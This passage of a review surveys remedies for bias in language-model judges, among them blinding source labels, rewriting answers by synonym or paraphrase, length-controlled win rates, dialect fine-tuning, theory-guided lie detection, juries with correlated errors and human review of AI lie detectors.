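Removing source labels prevents a judge from reacting to them. When Germani and Spitale named no author, the models they tested agreed with nearly all of the statements, whichever model had written them. Removing labels takes little effort, but it also removes evidence when a source has a good or bad record.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tested blinding on models that answer a question, read another model's answer and then answer again. When the two answers differ, conformity is how often a model adopts the other's answer, and obstinacy is how often it keeps its own. In their mathematical model, the gap between the two is

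Δ = [(*α*<sub>peer</sub> − *α*<sub>own</sub>) + (*w*<sub>peer</sub> − *w*<sub>own</sub>)] / *N*,

where each *α* is the strength of the model's prior belief in that answer, each *w* is the weight it gives to an answer because of who wrote it, and *N* is the total strength of its beliefs after the update. If the debaters are copies of one model, the first difference averages out to zero, so any remaining gap must come from the labels.

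With the labels in place, Qwen2.5 32B had a gap of 0.608 on a collection of exam questions, which means it strongly tended to defer to the other model. Without them, the gap was 0.024. Removing the labels nearly eliminated this bias, but a small gap doesn't mean that the model picks the better answer, because a model that chose at random would also have a gap of zero.

Writing style can still reveal the author. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five judges compare pairs of answers to multiple-choice questions about long passages, with exactly one correct answer in each pair. When one of the answers was its own, DeepSeek-V3 chose it 73% of the time, though that answer was correct only 66% of the time. The three larger judges were more accurate overall but worse at rejecting their own wrong answers.

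Mahbub and Feng then had another model replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. The judges recognised their own answers less often and chose their own wrong answers less often. The same edits had much less effect when judges compared two other models' answers, so worse text was probably not the only reason for the change. However, the improvement was measured on questions that the judge had answered wrongly, where any shift away from its own answers looks like an improvement.

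### Rewriting texts in a common style

Mahbub and Feng tested a more complete change of style than two synonyms by having each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Unlike the synonyms, this made the judges more likely to prefer their own wrong answers. Since the two answers no longer differed in style, the judges seem to have chosen the one they agreed with, which was their own.

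*Beyond the Surface* (2025) found the opposite with a different method. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in a third style, either "attractive" or humorous. The attractive style cut a measure of self-preference from 18.7% to 7.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3% to 1.4% for the 70-billion-parameter version. The choice of style may explain the conflict, since this study moved both texts away from the judge's style, while the other moved the rival's text towards it. The two studies also measured self-preference differently. Rewriting did not eliminate self-preference in either study, and it adds at least one model call for every text.

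Some evidence suggests that careful edits preserve quality. Mahbub and Feng's human raters judged the original and edited versions equivalent in 500 examples. Raters for *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) saw no measurable difference in quality after a model changed the tone or length of answers or added a citation.

Those checks don't show that the rewritten answers still express the original doubt. Someone might rate "I think it was 1931" and "It was 1931" as equally good answers, although the second makes a stronger claim. In the earlier example of two models that give the same 100 answers, the overconfident one won 70 comparisons to 30 because it never hedged. Rewriting every answer as a plain assertion would make the result 50–50, but it would also hide which 40 answers the calibrated model doubted. A judge that doesn't know the facts needs that information.

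A safer rewrite would convert hedges to a standard form, such as "60% sure", if the rewriter could estimate the number well. No published study appears to have measured how much honest uncertainty is lost when text is rewritten for style.

Rewriting African American English (AAE) testimony in standard English carries a similar risk. It would hide the dialect from the judge, but a rewriter that misread "I ain't seen nobody" as "I have seen somebody" would reverse the witness's claim, and a judge who saw only the rewrite could not notice. Anyone who uses this method should keep the original beside the rewrite so that a person can check it.

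### Adjusting the results for length and style

An analyst can also leave the texts alone and correct the results. Dubois and colleagues introduced a well-known version in 2024, the length-controlled win rate, for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model compares chatbots' answers. In simplified form, the adjustment fits an equation to many comparisons:

log[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = *a* + *bx*.

Here *P* is the probability that the judge prefers model A's answer to model B's, *x* is how much longer A's answer is, *b* is the effect of length on the judge, and *a* is A's advantage when the lengths are equal. The adjusted win rate is the value of *P* when *x* is 0.

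Suppose A wins 60% of its comparisons with B, A's answers are all one unit longer, and *b*, estimated from comparisons among many models, is 0.5. The log odds of a 60% win rate are about 0.41, so *a* is −0.09 and the adjusted win rate is 48%, which means A's lead came from length. The equation can also include terms for headings, lists or hedges, and the calculation needs no further model calls.

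The method assumes that length is not itself a merit. Soumik also tested pairs in which the shorter answer was a cut-down copy of the longer one, and the judges rightly preferred the complete version 88–100% of the time. An adjustment that treated all of this preference as bias would penalise thorough answers. Adjusting for hedging would cause the same problem when the speaker's hedges accurately reflect their uncertainty.

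This method is established for ranking chatbots, where errors on single comparisons matter less than the average. It does little to help when a model has to judge a single witness. Soumik recommends that anyone ranking models this way put the answers into the same format before judging, which deals with formatting but not with length.

### Training on paired dialect texts

Counterfactual fine-tuning trains a model to give a text and its dialect version the same score. Kondapally and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.1-8B with the tweet pairs from their study of dialect bias. They treated the scores the model had given each standard English tweet on its own as correct for both versions. They trained on 80% of the pairs and used the rest to choose settings and test the model. The method adjusts only a small set of added weights, so it needs only modest computing power, but it requires paired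 texts and access to the model's weights.

It is hard to tell which traits improved, because the paper gives three different lists. The results section reports that when the model rated one tweet at a time, the gaps were smaller for laziness, unsophistication and incoherence, but larger for intelligence, determination, articulation, sophistication, aggression and rudeness. The introduction instead lists improvements for intelligence, calmness, politeness, sophistication and articulation. A summary figure lists unsophistication, stupidity, incoherence, determination and sophistication.

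The signs of the effect sizes may explain this confusion. A bias against AAE gives a positive *d* for favourable traits and a negative *d* for unfavourable ones, so the same change in *d* can mean less bias on one trait and more on another. The evidence of improvement is strongest for unsophistication and incoherence, since both the results section and the figure include them among the improved traits.

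When the model scored two versions of a tweet in the same prompt, the gaps shrank for determination, sophistication, rudeness and aggression but grew for the other eight traits. This is probably because the model learned only from tweets rated alone, and not from pairs, where the contrast between the two versions stands out most. A natural next experiment would be to train it on side-by-side pairs.

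The training scores were also noisy. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B gave stable ratings across five runs for at most 27% of prompts, and for some traits it did so for only about 5% of AAE prompts. Even where the average gap fell, individual tweets and their translations were still rated differently. If half the pairs differ by one point in one direction and half by one point in the other, *d* is zero even though every pair is treated unequally.

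As an alternative to fine-tuning that requires no training, Kondapally and colleagues added the instruction "Do not let dialect influence your evaluation" to the prompt. They report that this reduced bias in side-by-side comparisons and sometimes worked better than fine-tuning, but in captions they describe the changes as small and mixed. The effect depended on the prompt's wording and varied between runs.

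All of these results concern traits. A similar trial for lie detection would need statements that researchers know to be honest or deceptive. It would have to measure both accuracy and equal treatment of the two dialects, because a judge that called every statement true would treat the dialects the same but catch no lies.

### Supplying a theory of deception

A model might judge honesty better if it knew the supposed signs of lying. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, from August 2026, tested seven theories on 700 statements, including hotel reviews, court testimony and denials of cheating. The researchers asked the theorists for their most important publications, then built a system that retrieved the six most relevant passages from them for each statement. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash together gave 39,200 verdicts.

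The retrieved passages made no difference to accuracy, which was 54.5% with them and 54.6% without. The share of statements judged true fell slightly, from 59.7% to 57.0%. If truths and lies were equally common, these figures imply a sensitivity (*d*′) of about 0.2 in both conditions and a fall in the threshold measure *C* from 0.25 to 0.18. The baseline prompt appears to have kept a short description of the theory, so the comparison doesn't show how the judges would have done with no theory at all.

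The choice of theory had a much larger effect on the threshold. The judges called only 32.2% of statements true with the verifiability approach, which holds that honest people offer details someone could check and liars avoid them, compared with 88.1% with truth-default theory. Average accuracy for the seven theories ranged only from 50.9% to 58.8%. The judges seem to have used the theory to decide what to assume when a statement gave them little evidence. Step-by-step reasoning had a similar effect in earlier tests, where it often moved the threshold without reliably improving sensitivity.

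### Stronger judges and juries

Replacing the judge with a stronger one reduces some biases. In the July 2026 audit *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, reversing the order of two answers changed 32% of verdicts from the smallest judge, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 12–15% from the much stronger MiniMax models. Across eight judges, the more accurate ones tended to change fewer verdicts (a correlation of −0.96). But upgrading did not always improve the judge. Among neighbouring models in each series, only the step from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B brought an improvement that remained statistically significant after correction, and only on two of the four datasets.

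Using a stronger model doesn't reduce every bias. The 2026 judges that hardly reacted to order still reacted to tone and citations. Larger judges were worse at rejecting their own mistakes in Mahbub and Feng's study, and larger models were more prejudiced against African American English in Hofmann and colleagues' tests.

A majority vote helps little when the jurors share errors. In the audit, the errors of repeated verdicts from one Qwen3 model had correlations of 0.944 to 0.972, and those from one MiniMax model 0.664 to 0.706. A standard formula shows how little independent information such votes contain. If *K* jurors' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about

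*K* / [1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*]

independent votes. However large the jury grows, this can't exceed 1/*ρ*, which is 1.05 when *ρ* is 0.95.

The audit predicts a jury's accuracy with a model in which the jurors' chance of being right varies from question to question. When *ρ* is high, that chance is close to 0 or 1 on most questions, so either nearly all of the jurors are right or nearly all are wrong. The table shows the model's predictions for hypothetical jurors who are each right 70% of the time.

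| Correlation of errors | Independent votes among five | Three jurors right | Five jurors right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 0.68 | 1.3 | 70.5% | 70.7% |
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 70.0% | 70.0% |

With a correlation of 0.95, five verdicts take five times as much computation as one and are no more accurate. The audit's real juries gave similar results. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time alone, 47.5% in a jury of three and 48.2% in a jury of five. Because it was right less than half the time, independent jurors would have been less accurate together than alone. On that benchmark, predictions that allowed for correlation were typically within one point of the juries' actual accuracy, while those that assumed independence were off by about eight.

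In the audit by Lukassen and colleagues, typed decision models and 2026 language models also changed their verdicts on largely the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95, so combining the two kinds in a jury would cancel few of these errors. Having the judges argue can be worse than a simple vote. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that four biases grew sharply after one round of discussion, though an additional model that reviewed the judges' separate verdicts was less affected by them. The critic in that study was instructed to disagree, which may itself have added some instability.

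### Human review of lie verdicts

Letting a person make the final decision, a common safeguard, can make a good detector's results worse. In the experiment with a fictitious AI lie detector, Loconte and colleagues simulated predictions that were right either 89% or 54% of the time. Each of the 373 participants read ten accounts of surgery, a car accident or a missed deadline, saw the detector's prediction on a scale from deceptive to truthful, and gave their own verdict on the same scale.

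The accurate detector alone had an AUROC of 0.90, while participants who saw its predictions scored 0.76. These scores correspond to *d*′ values of about 1.8 and 1.0. Participants with the weak detector scored 0.57, which was not significantly different from the 0.54 the detector scored alone.

On a 100-point scale, participants moved the accurate detector's "deceptive" predictions an average of 17 points towards "truthful", but moved its "truthful" predictions only 3 points towards "deceptive". This leniency alone can't explain a lower AUROC, so participants must also have ranked honest and deceptive accounts less accurately than the detector did. Those who thought they were better than the detector tended to change its predictions more.

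A 2021 study by Kleinberg and Verschuere, cited by Loconte and colleagues, had a similar result. A trained classifier was right 69% of the time, but accuracy fell to about chance when people could overrule or adjust its verdicts.

The participants had only the information that the detector had supposedly read, and they typically spent about 45 seconds on each account. An investigator with phone records or a second witness could correct errors that the participants could not. Real judge models also scored far below 89% on human lies in the tests described earlier, so people have more reason to doubt them.

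Neither experiment used a detector with a known bias against a group. If a detector falsely accused AAE speakers more often than others, people's reluctance to accept accusations might protect some of those speakers, but it would also leave more liars undetected in every group. To test human review as a remedy for dialect bias, researchers would have to build such a bias into the detector and see whether reviewers correct the judgments it distorts.

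### Effects by remedy

The last column shows whether the trial checked verdicts against known right answers or known lies, rather than measuring only preferences, ratings or changes in the verdict.

| Remedy | Bias tested | Effect | Tested on verdicts of truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric, reasoning and both orders combined | Formatting and length | Agreement with people up 11.5 points at best; Claude's formatting bias slightly higher | No |
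| Step-by-step reasoning | Formatting | Claude's bias score down from 0.68 to 0.49 | No |
| Rubric alone | Formatting and length | No significant gain in agreement | No |
| Averaging both orders | Order | Bias removed; accuracy changed by −0.2 to +3.8 points | No |
| Instruction to ignore order and length | Order and length | Padding still changed verdicts; no comparison without the instruction | No |
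| Removing "self" and "peer" labels | Deference to another model | Gap down from 0.608 to 0.024 | No |
| Replacing two words with synonyms | Self-preference | Judges chose fewer of their own wrong answers | Yes, right answers |
| Paraphrasing the rival in the judge's style | Self-preference | Judges chose more of their own wrong answers | Yes, right answers |
| Rewriting both answers in a third style | Self-preference | Down from 18.7% to 7.2% for one model | No |
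| Statistical adjustment | Length | Removes the estimated effect of length from rankings | No |
| Counterfactual fine-tuning | Dialect | Some trait gaps smaller, others larger; unreliable side by side | No |
| Passages on deception theory | Truth bias | Judged true down from 59.7% to 57.0%; accuracy unchanged | Yes, lies |
| Stronger judge | Order | Reversals down from 32% to 12–15% | No |
| Five verdicts from one model | Random and shared errors | Accuracy up from 46.3% to 48.2% | No |
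| Human review | Errors of a simulated lie detector | AUROC down from 0.90 to 0.76 | Yes, lies |
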